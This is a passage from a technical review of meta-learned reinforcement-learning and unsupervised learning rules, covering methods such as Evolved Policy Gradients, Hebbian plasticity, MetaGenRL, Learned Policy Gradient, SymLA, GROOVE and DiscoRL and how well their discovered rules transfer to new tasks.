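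Houthooft and colleagues partly agree. They write that the loss internalises the reward structures used in meta-training, and they count this as a merit, a step towards agents that learn from intrinsic motivation. They also remark that learning a reward function is trivial in many cases, such as learning to walk. The reviewer's suspicion is therefore plausible for the four reward-free families, but it does not explain everything. The PPO agents had the true reward and still learned more slowly, so the network must contain something more useful than a copy of it, perhaps a reward that gives better guidance along the way or a better formula for the updates. The first reviewer's simplified loss would have helped to decide between these explanations.

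The GoalAnt result is harder to explain as a stored reward, because a stored preference for moving right would have sent the new ants the wrong way. But that loss had the reward as an input, at least according to the appendix. Houthooft and colleagues therefore support their two most striking claims, learning without rewards and learning tasks from outside the training distribution, with different losses that take different inputs, and they do not show one loss that does both.

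### Speed bought with generality

The first reviewer asked where EPG starts to fail, since nothing guarantees its performance outside the tasks it evolved on. As an extreme example, Houthooft and colleagues replied that a loss evolved to make ants walk left and right is unlikely to be at all effective on a task as different as the Atari game Space Invaders. The loss could not run on that game without changes to the network, because its inputs are the ant's joint readings and motor commands, while an Atari agent observes a screen and presses buttons.

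PPO's loss works for both an ant that walks the other way and a game of Space Invaders. Houthooft and colleagues write that "EPG gains on performance by losing on generality." They can evolve an effective loss for one small family of tasks at a time, and they expect that much work remains before a learned rule is both faster than the standard ones and as general. The published paper reports no tests of the many cases between the ant and Space Invaders, such as a heavier ant, an ant with a missing leg, or a different robot with the same goal.

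## Can a learning rule be discovered that needs no rewards or labels?

Each reward-free loss in Evolved Policy Gradients could train only one kind of robot. In the same year, a group mostly at Google Brain looked for a rule that could train networks of almost any size on almost any kind of unlabelled data.

### A rule for unlabelled images

Unsupervised learning trains a network on unlabeled data, in the hope that the network's features, its internal activity, will make some later task easy. The designer has to choose a training objective, which may have little to do with the later task. Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Meta-Learning Update Rules for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, demonstrate this problem using a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them. As it trained on small photographs, the autoencoder kept improving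 on its own objective, but a classifier that used its features became sharply less accurate.

Metz and colleagues therefore learned the rule itself and scored it by how useful the features were. The network being trained is a plain stack of fully connected layers. Every neuron has a copy of one small "update network", and all the copies share the same parameters φ. One update works like this:

1. A batch of unlabelled examples passes forward through the layers.
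2. A learned function of the top layer's activity produces a signal that travels back down. In backpropagation, the usual way to compute gradients in a network, that signal would be the output's error, but here there is no target and so no error.
3. At each neuron, the update network combines the neuron's own activity with the signal from above and produces 64 numbers.
4. Each weight changes by an amount that depends on its present value and on the numbers at the two neurons it connects.

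The signal travels down through its own set of weights, which the same rule also updates. Metz and colleagues chose separate weights because they wanted something closer to biology than backpropagation, which sends errors back through the forward weights. They call the rule "neuron-local", but four of the ten terms in the weight update use information from other neurons in the same layer. They included these terms because, without them, many neurons in a layer tend to develop nearly identical features.

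Only the outer loop uses labels. After the rule has trained a network for a while, the program runs a few labelled examples through the network and fits a linear regression from the features to the labels. It tests the regression on a second small batch. A linear model can do little by itself, so a good score means the features already separate the classes. The outer loop adds up these scores during training and improves φ with a truncated meta-gradient.

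Meta-training ran on 512 workers for about eight days and updated φ about 200,000 times. The tasks came from photographs and from images of letters in many fonts, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels or smaller. For each task, the program also shuffled the pixels into a random order, so the rule had to learn from the data which pixels were neighbours.

### New images, larger networks and film reviews

Metz and colleagues then froze the rule and changed one thing after another.

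| What changed | In meta-training | In the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | photographs and letters, up to 16 × 16 pixels | handwritten digits and clothing, up to 28 × 28 | better features than the autoencoder's |
| Depth | 2 to 5 layers | up to 11 layers | still learned |
| Width | 64 to 512 neurons per layer | up to 10,000 | still learned, and used the extra neurons |
| Neuron's response | ReLU (zero below a threshold, then a straight line) | two smoother or leakier variants | little or no loss |
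| Neuron's response | ReLU | a step from off to on | twice the performance of an untrained network |
| Kind of data | images | film reviews, as counts of 1,000 words | gain of almost 10%, later lost |

A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. The learned rule could still make progress because it does not use the network's gradients.

On the digits and clothing, the classifier got ten labelled examples per class, or 100 in all. It did better with the rule's features than with an untrained network's, and better than a network trained directly on those labels. A network trained on so few labels is not a very demanding baseline, and the autoencoder was the only other unsupervised method compared.

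Classifying film reviews was the task furthest from the rule's meta-training, and its clearest failure. After 30 hours of meta-training on images, the rule was almost 10% better than an untrained network at telling positive reviews from negative ones. After 200 hours that gain had disappeared, although performance on new image datasets was still improving. Metz and colleagues call this meta-overfitting and add that accuracy on the reviews was low in any case. The advantage of stopping at 30 hours could not be seen from the image scores, so finding it required labelled reviews.

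Shuffling the pixels gives the rule an advantage over methods that transfer features. Metz and colleagues trained a prototypical network, which learns features from labelled tasks and reuses them on new ones, and it performed much worse when the pixels were shuffled. But the pixels in real photographs are in order, so reusing features may well be the better choice for someone who already has labelled photographs and wants to classify more.

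Perin, Anselmi and Deny (2026), in *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules*, have since tried a simpler kind of local rule. Each layer gets its own loss, a weighted sum of simple products of nearby weights and activities, and the outer loop learns the coefficients. In one test, they discovered rules on the digits 0 to 4 and applied them to the digits 5 to 9, using a single row of pixels from each image. Only the first of the three layers had no access to labels. Accuracy was 67%, compared with 71% for backpropagation and 63% when the first layer stayed at its random starting weights. The discovered rule did no better than principal component analysis, a classical label-free method, which gave 68% when they used it to set the first layer and trained the rest normally.

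### Weights that organise themselves

A much older family of local rules goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons at both ends are active together. Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Meta-Learning through Hebbian Plasticity in Random Networks*, let evolution strategies (ES) find rules of this type for agents that drive and walk. After every time step, the weight from neuron i to neuron j changes by

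Δw = η(A·oᵢoⱼ + B·oᵢ + C·oⱼ + D)

where oᵢ and oⱼ are the activities of the sending and receiving neurons. A is the coefficient of Hebb's original term, B and C respond to one neuron at a time, D is a constant drift, and η sets the speed. If A = 1, C = −0.5 and the others are zero, for example, the change is η·oⱼ(oᵢ − 0.5). While the receiving neuron's activity is positive, the connection strengthens if the sender's activity is above 0.5 and weakens if it is below.

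Each connection has its own five coefficients. The walking robot's network has 12,288 connections, so ES had to find 61,440 numbers. It never evolved the weights. The program drew new random weights at the start of every episode, and after that only the rule and the robot's sensor readings changed them. ES received the return after each episode, but the agent had no access to it.

The best evolved rules averaged 872 points in a car-racing game played from the screen image, over 100 episodes that each started from different random weights. A network with fixed weights evolved directly by ES averaged 711. Najarro and Risi cite 865 for PPO and 914 for the strongest method they knew of.

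For the walking task, ES scored each rule by how far a four-legged robot walked in 1,000 steps, averaged over an intact body and one with a damaged right front leg. The final test added a body with a damaged left front leg.

| Body | In training? | Evolved Hebbian rule | Evolved fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | yes | 1,051 | 1,604 |
| Damaged right front leg | yes | 1,019 | 1,431 |
| Damaged left front leg | no | 452 | 68 |

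The fixed-weight network walked about 40 to 50% further than the Hebbian network on the bodies that ES had trained it for, but it hardly moved on the new one. The Hebbian network covered 452 units on the new body, well over the 100 that Najarro and Risi count as solving the task.

These figures come from the best networks of a single evolutionary run. Results on the unseen damage varied a lot, and Najarro and Risi could not explain why some rules generalised and others did not. They give the number of runs as three in one place and five in another. The fixed-weight network also had no memory, so it could not adapt. A recurrent policy such as RL² would have been a stronger baseline.

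How much the robot learns during an episode is debatable. When Najarro and Risi switched the rule off partway through, they found that 30 to 80 steps were enough to turn random weights into good ones, which is very fast for trial and error. The network also recovered within a few steps after they set a third of its weights to zero. The rule has five evolved numbers for every connection, which is ample room to store a way of walking, so the updates may largely be converting that stored information into weights. The result with the unseen injury is some evidence of real adaptation, although the injury mirrors one that ES had used. Because the rule's numbers are tied to individual connections, it fits only a network of exactly that shape, whereas the rule that Metz and colleagues found can be applied to networks of other shapes.

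Researchers have continued to use this formula for robots. *Bio-Inspired Plastic Neural Networks for Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Complex Animal-Inspired Robots* (2025) applied evolved Hebbian rules to robots modelled on a dung beetle, including a physical one that started walking in response to its foot contacts. The weights settled into a repeating cycle under good rules but drifted in one direction under unoptimised ones. The formula doesn't limit how large a weight can become, so *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) rescales every layer by its largest weight after each update.

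### Losses that carry extra information

A third way to learn without feedback is to build the feedback into a loss in advance. In *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) train a small loss network by meta-gradient, using a second, ordinary loss to score each updated model. The second loss is used only during meta-training, so it can include information that won't be available later.

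Bechtle and colleagues' simplest example fits the model sin(ωx) to data from sin(νx) by adjusting ω to match the one unknown, ν. The squared error between predictions and data has many local minima, and gradient descent gets stuck in the wrong ones. During meta-training, they scored each update by (ω − ν)², the squared distance to the true answer. The learned loss itself receives only the data and the predictions, as squared error does, but it has a single minimum, and gradient descent on it no longer gets stuck.

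Other experiments used the same approach for robots. In one, a model learned to predict the torques a robot arm needs, and the outer loop received the arm's true inertia matrix, which is available in simulation but not on a real arm. On two simulated arms, the resulting loss trained better models than either squared error or a loss learned without the matrix. In Mountain Car, the car's engine is too weak to drive straight up a hill, so a car that always tries to reduce its distance to the goal never reaches it. Bechtle and colleagues supplied intermediate goals during meta-training only. New policies trained with the finished loss reached the top after a few updates, while a loss learned without those goals failed, as did a standard trajectory optimiser.

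For reinforcement learning, the loss network receives states, actions, the probabilities of those actions and the location of the goal, but no rewards. On a reaching arm and a four-legged robot, agents trained with this network needed about a fifth as many samples as PPO to reach 80% of task performance, not counting meta-training. The goal's location already specifies what the agent should do, as it does in the reaching tasks in Evolved Policy Gradients.

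### Rewards that the agent learns for itself

*On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) keeps a human-made learning rule and learns the reward that goes into it. A second network, with parameters φ, takes each state and action and produces an intrinsic reward between −1 and 1. The policy takes a policy gradient step on a weighted sum of this reward and the task's own reward, called extrinsic. Then φ takes a step that would have made the updated policy earn more extrinsic reward. If making an action more likely raises the task return, the intrinsic reward for that action goes up. Both networks learn together in one training run, without a separate meta-training stage.

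Adding the learned reward to A2C, a standard actor-critic method, improved the score on all 15 Atari games tested, by more than 10% on nine of them. However, for each game Zheng and colleagues compared the best of up to 24 settings of their method with A2C at its default settings, so some of the smaller gains may come from having more attempts. Their test on simulated robots is fairer because they did no tuning for individual robots. They held back the extrinsic reward and delivered it every 20 steps, which makes it hard to tell which action produced it. Adding the learned reward, which arrives at every step, improved PPO's performance on four of the five robots and worsened it on the Ant.

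They also trained policies on the intrinsic reward alone. This worked about as well as the mixture on three of the robots, worse on Hopper and better on HalfCheetah. The policy never received the task's reward, but the network that generated the intrinsic reward received it throughout training.

*What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019) moved reward learning to an outer loop that spans many agents' lifetimes. Something like curiosity emerged where it helped on the training tasks. The rewards also worked for agents with different action sets and learning algorithms, but transferred policies did not. The paper attributes this to rewards storing what to achieve and policies storing how to achieve it. The original method works only with policy gradient agents, but *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) derives a version of the update for any reinforcement-learning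 agent.

### What "without rewards" means

Almost all of these experiments used rewards or labels in the outer loop. The methods differ in which of these, if any, a new learner still receives.

| Method | What the new learner receives | What the outer loop used |
|---|---|---|
| Metz and colleagues | unlabelled examples | labels on other datasets |
| Najarro and Risi | sensor readings | distance walked, or track covered |
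| Bechtle and colleagues (reinforcement learning) | states, actions, goal location | rewards, sometimes with extra goals or demonstrations |
| Zheng and colleagues (intrinsic reward only) | a learned reward | the task's reward, during the same run |

"Without rewards" fairly describes the middle two but is misleading for the last. Even for the middle two, it describes only the finished rule. Before freezing their rule, Metz and colleagues used labelled examples to score it on about 50 million short stretches of training (200,000 changes to φ, each based on an average over 256 stretches).

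The results are still useful despite this hidden supervision, because labels for one set of images can help with another set that has none. But the supervision does limit the kind of task a finished rule can handle. Suppose two tasks differ only in whether they reward forward or backward motion, much as in the directional families of Evolved Policy Gradients. An agent that learns only from its sensors ends up with the same policy in both, and if that policy earns 500 on the first task, it earns −500 on the second. Meta-training therefore cannot raise the average above zero. Such an agent could still adapt to a damaged leg, because the robot's sensors register the damage.

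A learner needs some feedback to handle a change of goal. Najarro and Risi suggest a reward input as future work, and reward-modulated Hebbian rules already have one. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments* (2026), each connection keeps a fading trace of joint activity, and its weight changes by that trace multiplied by how far the current reward exceeds its recent average. The features that Metz and colleagues produce have the same limit. Someone might want to sort handwritten digits by value or by pen thickness, and only the labels used to fit the classifier can specify which.

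The outer loop can also work without labels. In two further experiments, Perin and colleagues scored their rules by how well a network reconstructed its input, and by a self-supervised loss that favours similar features for altered copies of one image. Both sets of rules learned on digits that had not been used to discover them, though more slowly than backpropagation. But a network can get better at reconstruction while its features get worse for classification, which is the difficulty Metz and colleagues started from. Labels can also influence learning through human choices. The hand-designed rules in *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy* (2026) learn visual features without labels, but the researchers in effect acted as the outer loop, using a classifier's accuracy on labelled images to guide their choice of settings such as batch size.

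A signal fixed in advance can also go wrong when the world changes. Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, searched for intrinsic rewards in small grid puzzles with keys and doors. Each candidate gave the agent four "needs" and rewarded it for relieving them by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, or using a door or box. PPO agents received this reward in addition to the task's own. On a puzzle that the search had not used, agents did better with the selected reward than with the task's reward alone, but they solved the puzzle in only 4 of 20 runs. With an earlier reward that Metoyer had wired by hand to respond to keys and locked doors, agents solved it in all 20.

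Metoyer then returned to a puzzle from the search and added an action that set all the needs to zero, so the agent could earn reward by relieving them without making any progress on the task. The success rate, averaged over training, fell from 0.829 to 0.136, below that of PPO with no intrinsic reward. An earlier hand-designed reward had failed in the same way, so the search did not create this weakness. The weakness remained because the search never scored candidates on a puzzle that contained the shortcut.

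## What makes a learned rule transfer to new kinds of task?

The loss network in Evolved Policy Gradients has separate weights for every sensor reading and motor command, so a loss that Houthooft and colleagues evolved for the one-legged hopper has the wrong number of inputs for the four-legged ant. Padding the shorter lists with zeros would make the sizes match, but the loss would then apply weights fitted to the hopper's knee to whichever ant measurement was in that position. Even the GoalAnt test kept the same body and changed only the target's direction.

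Every reinforcement-learning agent, whatever its body, receives rewards, gives its chosen action some probability and can make predictions, so a rule that uses only such quantities can run on any task. How well it trains agents on a new kind of task may depend on whether it treats all of a network's inputs, outputs and weights alike, and on how varied the meta-training tasks were.

### A loss for any number of motors

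In 2019 Kirsch and colleagues built a loss that does not take the state as an input. Their method, MetaGenRL, uses a critic to get a gradient for the loss. The loss is an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to retain information over many steps. It processes recorded experience from the last step to the first, so by the time it reaches an action it has already processed the rewards that came afterwards and can give the action credit for them. At each step its inputs are the reward, the time step, the critic's value estimates for the current and next states, the action the agent took, and the action the policy would now choose.

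Robots have different numbers of motors, so the two action inputs vary in length. The network applies the same weights to each motor's pair (action taken, action now preferred) and averages the results. The average has the same size for three motors as for eight, and the gradient still reaches each motor's output through that motor's own pair.

Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained losses on different sets of simulated machines and used each finished loss to train new agents. These are the average returns on machines that the loss had not trained on:

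| Test machine | Loss from one other machine | From two others | From four others | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,366 (LunarLander) or 3,646 (Hopper) | 4,160 | 3,106 | 1,455 | 8,315 |
| Hopper | 2,717 (LunarLander) | 2,363 | 2,452 | 1,894 | 2,718 |
| LunarLander | −62 (Hopper) | 18 | −148 | 187 | 288 |

DDPG is a hand-designed actor-critic method that improves its policy by differentiating the critic. MetaGenRL's loss cannot represent DDPG because the loss's gradient does not flow through the critic.

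A loss that had been used only to train spacecraft to land could train a two-legged runner to three times PPO's return. RL² did much worse on machines it had not trained on, with returns of 5 on Hopper and −479 on LunarLander. On HalfCheetah, which it had trained on, it reached 5,180 and beat MetaGenRL. MetaGenRL also failed to transfer to LunarLander.

Kirsch and colleagues expected that training on more machines would help, but they found no significant improvement and sometimes a decline. They suggest that the loss may be too simple, since it has no access to observations and so can't easily tell the machines apart. Their settings may also have needed more tuning for the larger sets.

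Kirsch and colleagues' study of the LunarLander runs suggests that a loss also needs to be trained with agents at different stages of learning. Even when the loss had been trained on LunarLander, some new agents got stuck early on. The agents in meta-training had quickly learned to land, and after that the outer loop mostly adjusted the loss to suit policies that were already good. In tests, later versions of the loss were worse at training new agents. The researchers propose keeping some older, weaker policies in the population.

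### Learned Policy Gradient

MetaGenRL still depends on a critic that people designed. When Kirsch and colleagues withheld the value estimates from the loss, the new agents made no meaningful progress. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, set out to discover a replacement for the critic along with the policy update. Their rule is called Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), and one update works like this:

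1. For each state s, the agent's network produces its action probabilities and a prediction vector y(s), which consists of 30 numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Nobody specifies what y should predict.
2. The agent acts for 20 steps and records what happens.
3. An LSTM runs backwards over those steps. At each one its inputs are the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor γ, the probability that the policy gave to the action it chose, and the prediction vectors for the current state and the next.
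4. For each step the LSTM produces two targets: a single number π̂ for the policy and a vector ŷ for the prediction.
5. The agent changes its parameters θ in the direction

Δθ ∝ E[π̂ ∇log π(a|s) − c ∇D(y(s) ‖ ŷ)]

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient with π̂ in place of the return. A positive π̂ makes the action more likely, and a negative π̂ makes it less likely. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of y log(y/ŷ) over the 30 components. It is zero when the prediction y equals its target ŷ, so this term moves y towards ŷ, and c sets the strength of that pull.

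At the start of meta-training, y is useless. It affects the agent's behaviour only if the LSTM learns to use it when computing π̂, and using it helps only if ŷ has made it informative. The outer loop therefore has to learn to make y informative while also learning to use it.

Bootstrapping uses predictions for later states to set targets for earlier ones. It is useful here because most training episodes last between 20 and 2,000 steps and each update covers only 20. Suppose an episode takes 60 steps and only the last one gives a reward. The LSTM can pass information about that reward back as far as step 41 by setting the target ŷ for the states along the way. The next time the agent passes through steps 21 to 40, the LSTM's inputs include the prediction for the state at step 41, so it can pass the information back another 20 steps. On a third pass, the information reaches the first action.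 Oh and colleagues left the outer loop to discover bootstrapping.

In a grid world with fixed goals, the finished rule made some components of y large near the rewarding squares, and these large values spread to neighbouring squares, much as true values do. Oh and colleagues then trained a small network to recover the true values from y. At the discount factor in use, 0.995, it was almost as accurate as the same kind of network given the output of a standard value-learning method. The network trained on y could also recover values for lower discount factors, which could not be recovered from the standard method's single number. In another test, two different random starting predictions converged to almost the same vectors, although no theorem guarantees this for a learned rule.

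Meta-training used a meta-gradient truncated to five agent updates, and it was unstable without extra measures. Oh and colleagues penalised overconfident predictions and large targets. They also used a separate program to choose the agent's step size for each environment. A single step size could suit one environment but be far too large for another, which would give the rule contradictory meta-gradients. The outer loop computed its meta-gradient with A2C, so a hand-designed critic still helped to train the rule, but agents trained under the rule had no access to the critic.

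### From grid worlds to Atari

All 15 training environments were toys, five of each kind:

- *Tabular grid worlds*, where the agent moves around a small board and collects objects worth 1 or −1. The objects stay in the same places throughout an agent's life, and the agent is simply a table with one entry per state.
- *Random grid worlds*, where the objects change places every episode, so the agent needs a neural network.
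- *Delayed chains*, where the first of 5 to 50 actions decides whether the episode ends with a reward of 1 or −1. Some chains add random rewards along the way, and one hides two useful bits of information among 20 random ones.

On most of these tasks, LPG agents did better than A2C agents. Oh and colleagues also meta-trained a version with a standard value function in place of y, which did much worse than LPG and not clearly better than A2C. So on familiar tasks, much of the benefit came from meta-learning what to predict.

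They then froze the rule and used it on 57 Atari games. An Atari agent has a large network that processes the screen, but the rule receives the same six quantities as in the grid worlds, so it needs no changes. LPG agents finished above the human score on 14 games. LPG did worse than A2C overall but beat it on a few games, including Tutankham. LPG agents learned slowly on Breakout and settled early on a poor policy on Yars' Revenge.

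People still had to tune LPG for the move from toy tasks to Atari, as they do with hand-designed algorithms. Oh and colleagues chose the final rule, the step size and the weight c by their results on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing. For the Atari runs, they also subtracted a learned baseline from π̂, a technique used to reduce noise in policy gradients, and report that this helped slightly. Neither step explains how a rule discovered on small boards could train agents on the other 55 games.

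The training tasks affected how well the rule transferred. Oh and colleagues compared rules learned on three sets of toy environments by counting the games on which each rule beat the human score. The count rose as the sets grew, and adding the delayed chains raised it significantly. They infer that a small, carefully designed set of tasks might be enough to learn a general rule. However, the larger sets also contained new kinds of task, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of their type.

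### Rules that treat every input alike

Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, offer a different explanation, which starts from backpropagation. In a simple layer, gradient descent changes the weight from unit a to unit b by

Δw = −(step size) × (activity of a) × (error at b)

Because the same formula applies to every weight, the rule works for a network of any size, and the order of the inputs and outputs doesn't matter. If someone swapped two of a robot's sensor cables before training, a new agent with random weights would learn just as well on average.

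A learned loss keeps this symmetry only if it also treats the agent's outputs alike. LPG does, because it receives the probability of the chosen action but not which action it was. MetaGenRL does too, by applying the same weights to every motor. The loss in Evolved Policy Gradients has separate weights for each motor and each sensor, so it can favour one over another. RL² has even less symmetry, since every number in its hidden state has its own weights.

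Kirsch and colleagues describe a family of two-armed bandits in which the first arm always pays much more. RL² would learn to pull the first arm at once and ignore the rewards. That is optimal for those bandits, but if the arms paid 0.1 and 0.9 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, it would collect about 10 in 100 pulls, when the second arm would have given about 90. A symmetric rule cannot favour the first arm in advance, so it can only learn to find the better arm from the rewards.

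To test whether the symmetry itself helps, SymLA builds it into a method that doesn't use backpropagation. A small LSTM replaces each weight in the agent's network. All the LSTMs share the same parameters and differ only in their hidden states, which change as the agent gains experience. Each receives the current reward and exchanges messages with the others in its row and column. Evolution strategies (ES) trained the shared parameters and, for comparison, an ordinary RL² network.

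On two-armed bandits where neither arm was favoured, the two methods did about equally well, as expected. Kirsch and colleagues then changed the tasks:

- *The order of sensors and actions.* On CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart) and two other classic control tasks, shuffling the order made RL² fail and had no effect on SymLA.
- *Which object is good.* In a grid world, hearts were worth 1 and traps −1. After the researchers swapped the rewards, RL² kept collecting hearts, while SymLA agents learned to collect traps.
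- *The whole task.* They meta-trained both methods on a grid world and tested them on CartPole. SymLA agents improved with experience and RL² agents did not.

The shuffling result follows from the design, since shuffling cannot affect a rule that ignores order. The move from the grid world to CartPole is more informative because the design does not guarantee that it will work. Grid-world observations consist of zeros and ones while CartPole's vary continuously, so Kirsch and colleagues had to mix the observations with new random weights for every agent during meta-training. They compared the agents with a random policy, which does not show how SymLA would compare with PPO.

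Symmetry makes SymLA slower to run, and its agents have to relearn in every lifetime what RL² stores permanently. A SymLA network with one LSTM for each weight in RL² runs 256 times slower. In the unchanged grid world, RL² collected hearts from the first episode, while SymLA agents started with a reward close to zero.

Symmetry also does not prevent a rule from specialising. Kirsch and colleagues meta-trained SymLA separately on bandits with 2, 8, 10 or 12 arms and measured the regret, which is the reward lost over 100 pulls compared with always choosing the best arm. The rule trained on 8 arms had a regret of 17 on 12 arms, the same as the rule trained on 12. The rule trained on 2 arms had the lowest regret on 2 arms, at 4.2 against 12 to 20 for the others, but it did far worse than they did on the larger bandits. All four rules had the same symmetries, so the difference came from the training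 tasks.

### Choosing levels by regret

Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, kept LPG's form and changed only the tasks. They drew levels from a large family of grid worlds that vary in size, walls, episode length and the number and behaviour of objects. Many random levels are trivial, some are impossible, and few are mazes, which require real exploration.

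The first experiments learned rules from fixed sets of levels and tested them on Min-Atar, four simplified Atari games. Increasing the number of random levels improved results overall, with a significant correlation on three of the four games, but which levels were used mattered more than how many. Five levels designed by hand by Oh and colleagues produced a better rule than 64 random levels, and on one game, Asterix, a better rule than 1,024.

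Designing levels by hand brings back the human effort that meta-learning was meant to save, so Jackson and colleagues looked for a way to recognise useful levels automatically. Choosing those with the lowest returns would mostly find impossible ones. Ideally one would choose by regret, the gap between the best achievable return and the return the agent actually got, but the best achievable return is usually unknown. They replaced it with the return of an agent trained by a hand-designed algorithm, and call the result algorithmic regret:

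regret(level) = return after training with A2C − return after training with the learned rule

Suppose the two returns are 0 and 0 on an impossible level, 1 and 1 on a trivial one, and 0.9 and 0.3 on a maze. Only the maze has positive regret, 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The score is high on levels that an agent can learn but learns badly under the current rule.

To test whether such levels are useful, Jackson and colleagues trained a rule, used it to score 10,000 new levels, and meta-trained a fresh rule on the highest-scoring ones. The new rule did better on Min-Atar than rules trained on the same number of random or handcrafted levels. Its advantage over random levels shrank as the sets grew. Above 64 levels, rules trained on high-scoring levels and rules trained on random levels won on about the same number of games. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to larger sets having to include levels with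 lower regret.

Their full method, GROOVE, updates the selection as the rule improves. It keeps up to 4,000 high-regret levels, and each new agent has an even chance of training on one of these or on a new random level. After meta-training only on grid worlds, GROOVE had a higher average score than LPG on 39 Atari games and a lower one on 17, and the two tied on Montezuma's Revenge. Both remained below the best hand-designed algorithms. On Procgen, a set of games whose levels are generated at random, GROOVE did better on two games, LPG did better on one, and the two were even on the fourth. Jackson and colleagues had picked those four games because A2C could learn them.

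In the grid worlds, where the optimal policy can be calculated, using its return in place of A2C's to compute the regret produced rules that did worse on all four Min-Atar games, even though the optimal policy is a stronger opponent. This is probably because an optimal policy needs no training, so the regret is also high on levels that no algorithm could master in the time allowed. PPO was also a worse opponent than A2C. It did less well than A2C in these grid worlds, and it uses techniques such as clipping that LPG cannot represent, so regret measured against PPO may favour levels that LPG cannot learn.

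Algorithmic regret should also become less informative as the learned rule improves. If the rule matched A2C on every level, regret would be zero everywhere, and selecting levels by regret would be no better than chance. A stronger rule would need a stronger opponent, and the result with PPO suggests that the rule would have to be able to imitate that opponent's methods.

### Inputs, symmetry or varied tasks?

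The GROOVE and SymLA experiments best separate the explanations because each changes one thing. GROOVE and LPG have the same inputs and symmetry, so the 39-to-17 split in games must come from the levels. SymLA and RL² trained on the same tasks with the same outer loop, so their results differ because of their network architectures, and the main difference between those is symmetry.

No comparable experiment exists for restricted inputs. Kirsch and colleagues removed MetaGenRL's other inputs one by one but kept rewards and actions, because they expected disastrous results without them, and Oh and colleagues report no version of LPG that receives the state. The nearest evidence comes from LPG's LSTM, which clears its memory at the end of each episode. This improved generalisation in preliminary tests, and Oh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the rule being less able to exploit patterns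 peculiar to one environment. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), in which a language model evolves learning programs, reports a similar pattern. Fixed formulas applied to one number at a time transferred between walking robots, while running averages did not. However, this finding is based on comparing one program that transferred well with one that transferred badly, and the two came from different robots.

SymLA is also evidence that a rule can have access to the state and still transfer. It receives every sensor reading but cannot process any particular sensor differently from the others. On this view, the short input lists of LPG and MetaGenRL help mainly because they are a simple way to enforce symmetry. They also allow the rule to run on a new body, which is necessary for transfer but doesn't ensure that the rule works well there. For example, MetaGenRL's loss ran on LunarLander but trained agents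 to crash.

The same reasoning explains why no learned rule both transfers to new kinds of task and works without rewards. A reward-free loss for a walking robot must encode which input measures forward speed. A rule that treats all inputs alike cannot encode this, so the agent needs rewards to learn which inputs matter.

Symmetry allows many rules, and the meta-training tasks determine which one the outer loop finds. SymLA's two-armed bandits and Jackson and colleagues' random levels show that it can find a poor one. MetaGenRL did no better when trained on four environments instead of one, but this is weak evidence that the tasks don't matter, because four is few and three of them usually involved walking or running robots. The result also fits the finding that a few well-chosen levels can help more than many random ones. The best single source of transfer to HalfCheetah was LunarLander,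 which is not a walking robot.

The type of outer loop seems to matter less, since rules found by evolution strategies and by meta-gradients have both transferred. However, Goldie and colleagues argue that the outer loop's effect on generalisation deserves separate study.

So far researchers have mostly drawn their tasks from families that people designed, such as grid worlds. In *GREMLIN*, Gaspard (2026) tried random neural networks as environments instead. A rule trained on 16 of them beat its untrained version on all 26 test games but scored lower than DQN on most. Gaspard cannot yet say whether the shortfall arose because the tasks were too similar or because the meta-training was too short.

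## Can a discovered rule beat the ones people designed?

On Atari, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG) and GROOVE both performed worse than the best hand-designed algorithms. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), a DeepMind group that includes several of LPG's inventors, then published a successor, DiscoRL, in *Nature*. They report that it outperforms many existing reinforcement-learning algorithms and beats or roughly matches the best of them on several hard benchmarks.

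They also released a finished rule, which other researchers tested in three 2026 preprints, two of which share a first author. All three use small tasks, and none repeats DeepMind's evaluation at full scale. On these tasks, the rule beats standard algorithms in some comparisons and loses in others.

### How DiscoRL works

In LPG, the agent's network produces 30 numbers with no preset meaning, and an LSTM sets targets for them. DiscoRL agents make many more predictions, and a larger network, the meta-network, sets the targets. Luo (2026), in *Self-Discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, lists what the agent's network produces in the released version:

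- a policy;
- 600 numbers with no preset meaning;
- further predictions for each possible action;
- an estimate of the return.

The meta-network takes a recorded stretch of experience, including the rewards and the agent's predictions, and produces targets for the policy and the predictions. Gradient descent then moves the agent's outputs towards those targets.

LPG's rule gave the policy only one number per step, which could not control how the change in probability was divided among the actions the agent didn't take. In DiscoRL, as Gaspard describes it, the target specifies a probability for every action. Suppose the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the target is 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If the loss is cross-entropy, a standard measure of the mismatch between two distributions, its slope for each action's score is the current probability minus the target, which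 gives −0.1, 0.2 and −0.1. A step down that slope raises the scores of the first and third actions and lowers the second, whichever action the agent took.

The meta-network has two recurrent parts. One processes each recorded stretch of experience, and the other carries memory between updates throughout an agent's lifetime, whereas LPG's LSTM cleared its memory at the end of every episode.

Part of the released rule is still conventional. The estimate of the return has a fixed meaning, and its target comes from Retrace, a hand-designed formula for learning values from recorded experience. The rule also keeps running averages of two standard quantities, the advantage and the error in the value estimate. DiscoRL leaves less to discovery in this respect than LPG, whose agents had no human-designed value function.

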